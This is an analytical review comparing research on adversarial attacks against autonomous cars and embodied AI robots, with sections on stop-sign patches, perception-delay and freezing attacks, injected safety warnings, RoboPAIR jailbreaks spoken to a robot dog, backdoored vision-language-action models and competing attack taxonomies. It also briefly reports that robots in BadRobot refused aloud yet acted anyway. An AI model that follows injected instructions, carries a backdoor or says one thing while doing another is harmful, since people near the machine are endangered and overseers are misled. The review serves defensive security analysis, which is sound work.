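In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs make a car run the sign. They printed five altered signs, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often the detectors missed them. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and discarded its detections of the sign at the measured rates. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases on average, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

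The most successful attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%, an unweighted average over nine distance bands. Almost four-fifths of that figure comes from the five farthest bands, where the same detector failed to find even an ordinary stop sign. Another attack failed because the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph had to brake.

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which concentrates an attack on the distances where a missed detection can change what the car does. With SysAdv, the car crossed the line in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero, with rates ranging from 10 to 100% depending on the attack, detector and speed.

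The widely quoted "70%" is therefore a rise of 70 percentage points, from zero, in the share of simulated runs that end past the stop line. It doesn't count collisions, and it is based on only ten runs for each of six combinations. The team excluded combinations in which the car also ran an ordinary sign, although their first set of results shows no such cases.

The earlier attacks also failed because the car braked hard, at about 6 m/s² judging by the braking distances in the main test. When the team repeated one of these attacks at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. By the formula above, the car has to start braking 36 metres from the line at the gentler rate, instead of 20. The attack worked better at the longer distance, hiding the sign in 96% of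 images at 30 to 35 metres, compared with 12% at 20 to 25 metres.

Not every earlier attack failed. A T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of simulated runs without SysAdv and 82% with it. The finding that attacks fooled the model but failed on the road applies to stop signs, at the speeds and braking rates of the main test.

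### SlowTrack and the cost of a late answer

Some attacks cause harm by slowing perception. In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered camera images so that the detector reported many nonexistent objects. The tracker compares new detections with every object it remembers, so it slows down as false objects accumulate. On one common combination of detector and tracker, the delay reached 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for the better of two earlier attacks. A car at 35 mph travels 17 metres in 1.08 seconds.

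SlowTrack injected the measured delays into a simulated car running Apollo. The simulated car had to react to another car that was either changing lanes or at a junction with a stop sign. It crashed in 95% of 80 runs under the SlowTrack attack, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks and none without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70%, but the detailed results support 95%.

SlowTrack exploits the same memory that protected the car from missed stop signs. A tracker that keeps lost objects for more images tolerates more misses, but it also accumulates more false objects, and its worst-case workload rises in proportion to $R$. Shortening the memory limits the delay but makes it easier for a short run of misses to erase a real sign.

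The 95% and 70% figures measure different outcomes in different traffic, crashes in one case and cars that passed a line in the other, so they don't show that SlowTrack is the more dangerous attack. Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker can alter the camera image, and they leave open whether SlowTrack works in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds in a physical test with video filmed from a moving vehicle. This supports the idea that such delays are possible in the physical world, but a delay is still a model-level failure.

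### What the vehicles did

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues sort system-level results into four categories: crashing, losing the path, changing speed or braking unexpectedly, and ignoring a sign or traffic light. They divide crashes by whether the vehicle hit another vehicle, an object or a pedestrian. Only the study by Wang and colleagues reported crashes into pedestrians. The type of result tends to depend on the type of error.

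| Model's error | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | The car leaves its path and sometimes hits something | An altered billboard steers the car off the road |
| Missed or imaginary object | The car changes speed or crashes | A specially shaped cone goes undetected and the car hits it |
| Wrong label or decision | The car ignores a signal or hits another vehicle | A laser changes the colour that the car sees in a traffic light |

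The review also describes two chains of failure. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a model error that should cause a specific vehicle failure. For example, the attacker might reverse the predicted steering angle to push the car out of its lane. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any model error and sees what the vehicle does. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider targeted attacks more effective.

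The review lists 14 papers as targeted and five as untargeted, and Nassi and colleagues' paper on projected images is in both groups. Three papers, including the one on SysAdv, are in neither group, although the review's tables mark all three as seeking a specific failure. SysAdv belongs with the targeted attacks because its design starts from the stop line and works back to the detector.

The four categories describe movement but not severity. Scraping a kerb and hitting a wall both count as crashing into an object, and "changing speed" covers both a gentle slowdown in a car park and an emergency stop in front of a lorry. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also found little research on why some model-level attacks never cause system-level failures. Developers would want to know this so they can stop the attacks that do.

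### Success rates at the planning and execution stages

For a robot that writes a plan before it moves, researchers can count success at either stage. Suppose that they attack $N$ tasks. Let $p_i$ be 1 if the plan for task $i$ serves the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the attacker's desired outcome actually happens. The two attack success rates (ASR) are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{exec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

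In an invented example, researchers attack 200 tasks. They hijack the plan in 120 of them and get the outcome they wanted in 45. The planning-stage success rate is $120/200 = 60\%$, and the execution-stage success rate is $45/200 = 22.5\%$. A headline could give either figure as the attack's success rate.

If all 45 outcomes came from hijacked plans, the robot carried out $45/120 = 37.5\%$ of those plans as the attacker wished. The other 75 may have called functions that don't exist, as in POEX, or a safety check may have blocked them. A developer needs to know which of these happened, because an improved robot might execute a plan that an older one could not, but a working safety check would still block it. The execution-stage rate can also be higher than the planning-stage rate if researchers judge the plan by what the robot says, since the robots in BadRobot sometimes refused aloud and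 acted anyway.

Neither rate measures harm. Suppose that in 10 of the 75 unsuccessful attempts, the robot dropped a heavy box beside a worker. Those attempts still count as failures because the attacker wanted something else. If all 45 successful attempts were dangerous too, 55 of the 200 tasks, or 27.5%, ended dangerously. To estimate how much of that danger the attack caused, researchers would also have to run the 200 tasks without it, because some robots drop boxes even when they aren't attacked.

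Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should follow an attack through the robot's plan and actions to the final state of its surroundings. A paper that reports only the planning stage is still useful for testing a language model, but it gives little indication of what could happen to people near the robot.

### Integrity, availability, confidentiality and safety

Security engineers traditionally ask which property of a system an attacker has damaged. The three properties are integrity (nobody has improperly changed the system's information or actions), availability (the system works when people need it) and confidentiality (outsiders can't learn its secrets). For machines that move, Liu and colleagues add physical safety, and they record all four as attack objectives, separately from the entry point.

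| Attack | Property lost first | Possible physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| SysAdv hides a stop sign | Integrity of what the car perceives | The car hits someone at the junction |
| SlowTrack delays perception | Availability of up-to-date perception | The car brakes too late |
| An eavesdropper reads a security robot's plans | Confidentiality | None directly, though a burglar could use them |
| A false warning stops a warehouse robot | Integrity of the warning, then availability of the robot | Usually none |

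Physical safety, unlike the other properties, depends on the surroundings. The hidden stop sign always damages the integrity of perception, but it threatens safety only if someone is crossing. The record should include the attack's actual effect as well as the attacker's objective, because someone who wants only to halt a warehouse for an hour may injure a worker when the robots stop.

### When stopping is harmless

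Attacks that stop a robot seem mild because developers often treat stopping as the safe response to a problem. Two studies show that such attacks can easily succeed against the model.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) alters camera images to make VLAs stop producing movements, whatever instruction they receive. On average, 76.2% of the altered images left the model consistently inactive (95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for $\pi_0$). The attacker needs full knowledge of the model. The researchers used only simulation benchmarks and measured inactivity, not any resulting harm.

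An attack that freezes a robot can be hard to notice because the robot may look as if it has finished its task or is on standby. The camera also stays still, so the altered image continues to work, whereas an attack that makes the arm swing about tends to change the camera's view and so stop working.

Steinberg and Gal's attack needed no knowledge of the model. It added short safety warnings to the transcript of what a simulated household robot had heard. With three different warnings, Gemini-3-Flash ordered a complete stop in 98.3% of trials, and the most resistant of the four models did so in 79.2%. The paper's introduction reports the 98.3% as the result for conversations with several turns, but the highest rate in those was 87.0%.

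The attack could also disrupt the robot without stopping it completely. Steinberg and Gal count a trial as disrupted if the robot stops, raises a false alarm with a person or merely acknowledges the warning instead of continuing its task. When they told Qwen3-VL to distrust everything it heard, complete stops fell to 10% of trials, but disruption remained at 98%, mostly because the robot kept acknowledging warnings. By the paper's estimate, the attack accounted for only 31.5 percentage points of this disruption, and the paper gives conflicting figures for Qwen's ordinary behaviour.

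The instruction to distrust audio had a worse side effect, because all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A robot given this instruction could ignore a worker shouting that its arm is about to hit someone. Steinberg and Gal tested only defences written into the prompt. They recommend checking a sound's source before its transcript reaches the model, or leaving emergency stops to separate hardware.

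Whether a stop does any damage depends on the machine.

| Machine | When a stop is usually harmless | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | It holds still with an empty gripper, away from exits | It holds a heavy load above someone or blocks an escape route |
| Car on a motorway | It reaches the hard shoulder first | It stops in a lane with fast traffic behind it |
| Drone in flight | It hovers with enough battery to land later | Its motors stop, or its battery runs out above people |

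An attack on the warehouse robot usually causes delay. Steinberg and Gal describe a hidden loudspeaker that halts a robot arm sorting packages. The stoppage costs the operator money but doesn't hurt the staff. The danger grows if false alarms become routine and people learn to ignore the robot's alerts.

An attack that makes a car stop on a motorway affects only the car's availability, but it can kill people in that car and in the one approaching from behind. A driver who approaches at 110 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 124 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, braking alone will not prevent a collision.

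When an attack stops one component of a drone, the danger depends largely on which component it is. If the model that plans the route freezes, an ordinary flight controller may keep a drone with rotors hovering, which gives the operator some minutes to take over. A fixed-wing drone can't hover. If an attacker cuts power to the rotors at 30 metres, the drone reaches the ground at up to 24 m/s. RPAU, an attack in Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' collection, made drones freeze in response to objects that weren't there, but the word "freeze" alone is not enough to judge how dangerous that was.

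FreezeVLA's success rate would be the same in all three rows, because it measures how often the attack stops the model from issuing movements. The controller beneath the model determines whether the machine then holds its position, coasts or falls. Developers should therefore choose the fallback for each machine and situation. For instance, a car could slow down and leave the lane, as long as the software for this doesn't depend on the model under attack.

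### Impact and risk in ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers can grade such consequences using ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. Engineers describe a damage scenario, such as "the car brakes hard on a motorway and the car behind hits it". They then rate its impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

Safety ratings depend on how badly people are injured. Life-threatening injuries that people may well not survive are rated severe, and serious injuries that they will probably survive are rated major. Light or moderate injuries are rated moderate, and no injury is rated negligible. A motorway crash could be severe for safety but negligible for privacy, while a hacked camera in a parked car could be the reverse.

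These categories only partly match the security properties. Privacy corresponds roughly to confidentiality, and operational impact to availability. Integrity has no category of its own, because a false reading affects road users only through what the car does in response. The standard therefore complements lists of security properties, which describe damage to the system and can leave out damage to people.

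Engineers combine an attack's impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The standard lets each organization choose the matrix or formula, and the matrix below is one example.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a car hits the specially shaped traffic cone from the earlier feasibility example and swerves into oncoming traffic, the impact is severe. The risk is then 2 while the carmaker's models stay secret and feasibility is very low, 4 if the models leak and feasibility rises to medium, and 5 once anyone can print a finished design. If the cone is light plastic and the car only knocks it over, the impact is negligible and the risk is 1 in all three cases.

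### The same attack at another speed or with people nearby

The cone already had two ratings because each rating applies to one damage scenario, and an attack can lead to several. Wang and colleagues tested one version of SysAdv's altered stop sign at three speeds. Against the YOLO v5 detector, the car crossed the line in 10% of runs at 25 mph (after a further adjustment to the patch), 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The impact and risk ratings below are illustrative and all assume medium feasibility.

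| Speed and surroundings | Runs past the line | Safety impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, empty junction | 10% | Negligible | 1 |
| 35 mph, empty junction | 100% | Negligible | 1 |
| 25 mph, a car crossing | 10% | Major | 3 |
| 35 mph, pedestrians crossing | 100% | Severe | 4 |

The attack plainly doesn't keep its rating. People nearby make the largest difference, since no speed makes an empty junction dangerous to anyone outside the car. Speed affects both how often the car fails and how badly it hurts someone. The kinetic energy of a moving machine is

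$$E_k = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

so a car has almost twice as much energy at 35 mph as at 25 mph.

Load has a similar effect. A 50 kg delivery robot carrying another 50 kg has twice the energy at the same speed. A heavy load can also lengthen the braking distance. In the stop sign tests, an attack that never succeeded at 35 mph succeeded in up to half of the runs when braking was gentler. An altered sign that fails against an empty lorry might therefore work against a full one, even if the attacker's knowledge and equipment are the same.

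An engineer can't rate every combination of speed, load and bystanders. One reasonable approach is to rate the worst scenario that could plausibly occur where the machine operates, and to record the experiment's conditions alongside the rating. A robot that works behind a fence would then get a lower safety-impact rating than the same robot in a hospital corridor, and its rating would need revision if the owner removed the fence.

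The matrix has no obvious place for the share of runs that succeed. Feasibility describes the effort of carrying out the attack, and impact describes the damage if it works, so it is tempting to treat a success rate of 10% as a reason to lower one of them. For an altered sign that stays beside the road, this would be a mistake. If 20 similar cars pass it and each has an independent 10% chance of running it, the chance that at least one does is

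$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

An attack that succeeds 10% of the time is less of a threat if the attacker has to be present for every attempt, such as when aiming a laser at a moving car, because each failure takes time and risks discovery.

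## Where published classifications disagree

Surveys of attacks on robots and vehicles often put the same attack in different classes. Sometimes this happens because two surveys cover different machines, or because one sorts attacks by when they happen and another by where they enter. In other cases, a survey's own rules allow an attack to fit more than one class. A developer who looks up an attack needs to know the reason, because a difference in coverage does little damage once readers know about it, but an unclear rule can lead two engineers to repair different parts.

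### What each survey sorts by

In *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) propose classifying attacks by the attacker's capabilities, the target component and its vulnerabilities, and the impact on the system. However, the top level of their classification depends only on where a vulnerability originates. External vulnerabilities come from the surroundings or from hostile people, internal ones come from the system's own hardware, software or design, and mixed ones come from both.

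The other criteria appear only in parts of the lower levels. The branches for data, models and sensors are based on target, "advanced persistent threats" (long, stealthy campaigns by well-equipped attackers) on capability, and "denial of service" on impact. Xing and colleagues also define white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers and list common targets, but they use neither list to classify attacks.

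Attacks are hard to classify by origin because most need both a hostile outsider and a weakness inside the system. Xing and colleagues' example of a mixed vulnerability is a cyberattack that exploits a software flaw. A zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the developers don't yet know about, fits this description, but they list it as internal. They also cite the same source, on vehicle accidents linked to sensor failures, under both external and internal vulnerabilities.

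In their survey of VLA safety, Li, Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting attacks by whether they happen during training or at inference, when the trained model is in use. They divide defences the same way, to pair each threat with the stage at which developers can counter it. Sorting by time is practical for VLAs, which may have no separate planner or world state to name as the target.

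But the two classes are broad. Jailbreaks, adversarial patches and attacks that freeze a robot all happen at inference. The pairing is also inexact, since a backdoor enters during training but a check on the robot's movements may still stop it at inference. FlipVLA flips bits in a trained model's weights. If the attacker does this after installation, the attack fits neither class well, because it changes the model itself after training has ended.

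Li, Zheng and colleagues sort by what the robot can do. Their five layers build on one another, and each has an example:

- perception, as in a face-recognition door lock
- cognition, as in a museum guide robot that can hold a conversation
- planning, as in a self-driving car
- action and interaction, as in a robot arm or humanoid
- agentic systems, which add memory and the use of tools

Li, Zheng and colleagues classify attacks in layers, according to the robot's capabilities. Each new capability gives attackers new opportunities, and corruption in an inner layer can spread outwards. A developer adding memory to a robot can therefore look up the risks that memory brings. Placing a known attack is harder, because they list backdoors under perception, planning and action according to what the trigger changes, and one backdoor in a vision-language-action model may change all three. The order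 of the layers also doesn't suit every machine. Their example for planning, the layer before physical action, is a self-driving car, which acts physically whenever it moves.

The 2026 *SoK* by Gong and colleagues sorts papers into four layers: the foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks), the embodied system, the supporting ecosystem and governance. To prevent overlap, they assign each paper to the layer where the risk mainly enters, even if the harm appears elsewhere. For example, they put BadVLA under the foundation model because it plants a backdoor in the model, although the harm might be a collision. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule to find an entry point, but they have far more classes.

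The governance layer instead covers issues whose main implications lie outside the technical system, such as accountability and other social consequences. If a backdoored hospital robot injured a patient and the public lost trust in such machines, the attack would belong to the foundation model layer by its origin and to the governance layer by its consequences. The "effect" that Gong and colleagues record for each paper covers how well an attack works and how hard it is to notice, but not how badly it hurts people.

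### Where a printed patch belongs

Xing and colleagues compare several attacks on a system's inputs. In the table below, the middle columns give their descriptions of two of these attacks, and the last column applies the same properties to an adversarial patch on a stop sign.

| Property | Adversarial attack | Sensor spoofing | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Digital | Physical | Physical |
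| Target | The model's predictions | The flow of sensor data | The model's predictions |
| Mechanism | Altered input | Manipulated surroundings | Both |
| Impact | Misclassification | Physical consequences | Both, if the car runs the sign |

The patch fits the adversarial attack class by its target and the sensor spoofing class by its domain. Xing and colleagues list it among the spoofing attacks on vision sensors, so the domain seems to determine the class. The same pattern is therefore an adversarial attack when the attacker adds it to an image file, but sensor spoofing once it is printed and placed on the sign.

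Labeling attacks as digital or physical hides what a defender most needs to know, that an adversarial patch attacks the model and not the camera. The labels are still useful because they show whether the attacker has to go to the street, but they would work better as a separate entry for access.

The impact row has a similar fault, since it compares a model-level failure with a system-level failure even though the two can be stages of the same attack.

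Xing and colleagues also separate physical "command injection" from digital "prompt injection", which they treat as a form of jailbreak. They say command injection mainly targets physical systems, while a jailbreak exploits how a model generates responses. RoboPAIR did both when its creators read jailbreaks aloud to a robot dog, bypassing the language model's safety training and making the robot move.

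### Whether embodied AI needs a class of its own

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that a significant class of failures in these machines comes from mismatches between the parts of a system. These failures fit neither of the two familiar categories, which are weaknesses of language models, such as their response to jailbreaks, and flaws of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.

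A plan that makes sense in words can still be dangerous, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. For example, a robot told to "clear the area" may push too hard. A movement that is safe in one situation can also be harmful in another, as when an arm swings through a space where somebody is now standing. Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to action, partly because components rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are.

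The last reason is that steps which are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose that a monitor accepts any movement that is within $\delta$ of the planned one. If every error points the same way, the total error after $n$ steps can reach

$$n\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 1$ mm and $n = 200$, a tool could end up 20 cm from its planned position without any step failing the check.

These reasons explain well why embodied systems are hard to protect, but explain less about how an attacker gets in. To exploit the monitor's tolerance, an attacker would still have to poison the training data, alter an image or change a command. SilentDrift, an attack in Liu and colleagues' collection, uses a backdoor to produce this kind of gradual drift, so its entry point is the model's training. In a classification, the mismatch belongs under propagation path and impact. Ma and colleagues' argument is strongest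 for accidents, where there is no attacker and every part may work as designed.

Ma and colleagues argue that errors spread between components, but their table of attacks fits this argument poorly. It matches each of three kinds of attack with one broken assumption. Jailbreaks break the assumption that the robot's goals reflect what its user wants, altered inputs break the assumption that vision and language agree, and changes to the surroundings break the assumption that the robot's relationship with its environment is stable. If errors spread this way, many attacks should break more than one assumption. CHAI's printed signs, for example, change the surroundings and replace the robot's goal at the same time.

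Li, Zheng and colleagues object that the work by Ma and colleagues doesn't classify attacks and defences by component. That is fair, but Ma and colleagues set out to map attacks to assumptions. An engineer deciding which part to repair will find a list of components more useful, while a designer still choosing what the parts should trust may prefer a list of assumptions.

### Six attacks under seven schemes

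The table classifies six attacks from earlier sections under seven schemes. The LiDAR attack is the 2019 attack that made a car detect a false obstacle. The fabricated-data attack, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, adds or removes objects in what a car perceives by sending it false data from another vehicle.

A dagger (†) marks a label inferred from a scheme's definitions. The other labels are the survey's own, either for the attack or for a type of attack it names. The table ignores each survey's limits on machines and dates so that the definitions can be compared. The row for Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues gives their threat models.

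| Scheme | RoboPAIR | LiDAR spoofing | CHAI | GoBA | Fabricated vehicle data | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: origin | External | External | External† | External | External† | External |
| Li, Yin and colleagues: time | Inference | Inference† | Inference† | Training | Inference† | Inference |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues: capability layer | Planning | Perception | Cognition or planning† | Planning or action† | Perception† | Perception or action† |
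| Gong and colleagues: system layer | Embodied system† | Embodied system† | Embodied system† | Foundation model† | Supporting ecosystem† | Embodied system† |
| Ma and colleagues: kind of weakness | Language model (intent) | Cyber-physical | Language model (intent or surroundings)† | Language model (intent) | Cyber-physical† | Language model (vision and language)† |
| Liu and colleagues: entry point | User instructions | Perception and sensors | Physical semantic environment | Model, data and supply chain | Robot-to-robot communication† | Perception and sensors; execution control |
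| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues: threat model | Inside, at inference† | Outside | Outside† | Inside, at training† | Inside, at inference | Inside, at inference† |

More than half of the labels are inferences, so the table is better evidence about the schemes' definitions than about their authors' opinions.

Xing and colleagues' scheme classifies all six attacks as external, so its top level can't separate a spoken request from a poisoned set of recordings, although a developer would defend against them quite differently. Li, Yin and colleagues' scheme distinguishes only GoBA from the others. Liu and colleagues' scheme, which has twelve classes, gives each of the six attacks a different label or combination of labels.

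The same attack can be "external" in one classification and "inside" in another. Xing and colleagues use "external" to describe where a vulnerability originates. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define an inside attacker as anyone who can directly manipulate the data that the model receives. Someone who sends fabricated data from a different car still counts as an inside attacker under this definition, because the data goes straight into the victim's perception system.

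This definition works less well for robots that take spoken orders. Read literally, it makes every user an inside attacker, because a user's words are the model's input. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues rank inside attacks as harder to mount than outside attacks. That makes sense for a car whose camera feed an attacker can't reach without malware. The ranking is reversed for a robot dog that listens to anyone nearby, because talking to it is much easier than 3D-printing a traffic cone that its sensors can't detect.

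RoboPAIR's place in Gong and colleagues' scheme is also debatable. A jailbreak changes none of the examples they list for the foundation model layer, such as parameters or stored copies of the model, which favours classifying it under the embodied system. But the weakness comes from the model's safety training, so another reader could reasonably say the problem is "rooted" in the foundation model.

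### Why FreezeVLA has two labels

In FreezeVLA, the attacker alters camera images so that the robot stops moving. The attack's entry point is easy to classify with Liu and colleagues' twelve ordered questions. The answer to question 5, about raw images and other signals, is yes, so the analyst records perception and stops before reaching question 12, about execution.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless give the attack both labels. Their rules allow this, but their coding table doesn't mark which label is the entry point, and they discuss FreezeVLA under execution control. A reader could easily conclude that the attacker had interfered with the motors or the stopping mechanism.

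Liu and colleagues' table of mechanisms adds to the confusion because FreezeVLA fits two of its rows. The row for adversarial patches and sensor spoofing is assigned to perception, while the row for denial of service and freezing is assigned to execution control. Freezing is a result, which an attacker could cause with an altered image, a spoken warning or a backdoor. The second row therefore mixes an attack's mechanism with its effect, which Liu and colleagues insist elsewhere on keeping apart.

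Like FreezeVLA, two other attacks that Liu and colleagues discuss under execution control seem to enter elsewhere. Steinberg and Gal add false warnings to the transcript of what a robot has heard, and SilentDrift plants a backdoor during training. All five attack records with the execution label list another label first, so there may be less evidence on direct attacks against execution than that number suggests.

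The choice of label affects what an engineer does next. An engineer who reads "execution control" might add a timer that raises an alarm whenever the arm stays still for too long. The alarm is useful because it works whatever froze the arm, but the model would be as easy to attack as before. An engineer who reads "perception" would also test the model on altered images.

### Scope, organizing principle and unclear rules

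Disagreements between the surveys have three causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One survey leaves out the attack | A taxonomy of vehicles omits attacks on robot arms | State the exclusions beside each count |
| Organizing principle | Readers apply two schemes correctly and get different labels | GoBA belongs to "training" by time and "foundation model" by system layer | Record both properties |
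| Unclear rules | Careful readers of one scheme get different labels | A printed patch is both "adversarial" and "spoofing" | Rewrite the definitions and test them on new readers |

It makes sense to check first that both surveys cover the attack, since a missing attack has no label to compare, and then whether they classify it by the same property. "Training" and "foundation model" are compatible labels for GoBA, because an attacker can corrupt a foundation model during training. A fault in the classification rules, or in somebody's reading of them, is likely only if the surveys classify the attack by the same property and their labels still conflict.

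FreezeVLA illustrates all three causes of disagreement. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' taxonomy leaves it out because the taxonomy covers vehicles, and FreezeVLA attacks models that control robot arms. One survey classifies it by when it happens ("inference") and another by where it enters the system ("perception"), and both are right. It gets two labels under Liu and colleagues' scheme because one of the scheme's rules is unclear.

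Unclear rules can also put one attack in two parts of the same survey. Xing and colleagues discuss false LiDAR data under "sensor-to-model attacks", as a cybersecurity threat, and again under sensor spoofing. They might mean that the first attacker injects data after the sensor has produced it and the second shines a laser at the sensor. That distinction would be useful, because encryption can protect data sent from the sensor to the model but can't stop a laser. But they don't make it clear. They describe both attacks as injecting false data into sensors or the system, and they recommend both sensor fusion and encrypted sensor communication for the first.

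### How scope changes the conclusions

Only two of the six attacks in the large table, LiDAR spoofing and fabricated vehicle data, are among the 21 papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed. Of the other four, GoBA and FreezeVLA attack models for robot arms, and RoboPAIR and CHAI appeared after the search ended. Readers can easily allow for these limits, but the rules about learned models and system-level results have less obvious effects.

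Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include only attacks that exploit a learned model. They therefore include the 2019 LiDAR attack, whose false points had to fool a detector, but leave out a 2023 attack by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues that removes real obstacles from the LiDAR's data. In the 2023 attack, the detector correctly finds no obstacle because the data contains none.

The rule is logical, but a carmaker relying on the taxonomy would learn about attacks that create false objects, which newer LiDARs resist better, and miss attacks that hide real ones, which remain a danger. The rule also separates attacks with the same result. It includes an attack that uses false data from another vehicle to remove an obstacle from a car's perception, but excludes one that uses a laser to do the same.

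The same exclusion affects what the taxonomy shows about localization. None of the 21 papers describes an attack on a learned localization model, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that such models may be difficult to simulate faithfully. In their advice to practitioners, they write more broadly that attackers rarely target planning, localization and control directly. But attackers can use false satellite signals against localization even when it doesn't rely on a learned model. An engineer who relied on the advice might give the positioning receiver too little protection.

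Requiring system-level results also excludes evidence. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues left out three papers that tested attacks on vehicles but reported no system-level failure. They excluded many others for not running an attack on an autonomous vehicle, including the only two on autonomous ships. Their finding that research on ships is missing is correct for system-level experiments, but it doesn't mean that nobody has studied attacks on the learned models that ships use.

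Paper counts from such a collection can't show which part of a vehicle is weakest. Most of the 21 papers target object detection and tracking, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues take this as a sign that it is the most vulnerable component. They also note that researchers could reuse existing methods for attacking image models, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. Liu and colleagues' warning about paper counts applies here too.

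### The same papers counted in two ways

Classifying the same papers by a different principle can change the result. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues sort their 21 papers by the module under attack, and count end-to-end systems as a module. Liu and colleagues argue that a type of model is not an entry point, since an attacker still has to reach an end-to-end system through its inputs, training or outputs. The second row below applies Liu and colleagues' questions to the published summaries of the same 21 papers.

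| Sorted by | Result |
|---|---|
| Module under attack | Perception 13; end-to-end 7; prediction and planning 1; localization 0; control 0 |
| Entry point† | Perception and sensors 16; model, data and supply chain 3; world state 1; robot-to-robot communication 1 |

Five of the seven papers on end-to-end systems use patches, altered billboards or painted lines, so they move to perception and sensors. Two of the 13 perception papers move elsewhere. In one, another vehicle supplies false data, and in the other, malware changes the list of objects after the detector produces it. A few of the 16 papers now in perception and sensors are debatable, because their attacks need malware or some other break-in to edit the camera image, and another analyst might choose middleware as the entry point.

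Both rows are accurate. The first shows a company that builds end-to-end cars that seven papers concern its kind of system. The second is more useful to a company deciding how much to spend on protecting cameras and other sensors, because the first understates the problem.

### Whether different purposes justify different schemes

People who build classifications can reply that their schemes are meant for different users. Someone who maintains a collection of robot recordings needs to know which attacks happen during training. A warehouse fleet operator cares more about networks and suppliers, and a developer adding memory to a robot wants to know the risks of doing so. Rabitti and colleagues' work on cyber losses supports this reply, since they found that schemes based on methods of attack and schemes based on harm have different uses.

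Differences in scope and organizing principle are defensible. A survey of vision-language-action models (VLAs) need not cover satellite receivers, and using the term "inference" is not a mistake just because another paper uses "perception".

A scheme still has to serve its purpose. Xing and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into external and internal, which might help a company decide who is responsible for a repair, but they count data poisoning as external and supply-chain attacks as internal. If a robot maker downloaded poisoned recordings and a doctored program from the same website, the two attacks would fall into different classes, although the same team would probably have to deal with both.

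A classification's purpose doesn't excuse rules that give two answers for the same attack. Anyone who uses Liu and colleagues' records needs to know whether FreezeVLA's attacker started with the camera or the motors. A specialized purpose also limits the conclusions that a survey can support. A carmaker can use a taxonomy of attacks on learned models to see which of those models researchers have attacked, but not to justify worrying less about everything else.

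The surveys may not need so many separate schemes, because some already collect similar information. Liu and colleagues record each attack's life-cycle stage, mechanism, attacker access and security objective, among other things. Gong and colleagues record the target, stage, mechanism, access and effect. Anyone with Liu and colleagues' full records could sort them by stage and get something close to Li, Yin and colleagues' division between training and inference, without reclassifying the papers.

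Gong and colleagues grade an attacker's access as none, black-box, grey-box or white-box. Liu and colleagues have no grade called "none", but they add a "system-level" attacker who may be able to reach a robot's internal messages, network links or passwords. A program could match most training-stage attacks across the two collections, but somebody would have to read the papers to match the attackers' access.
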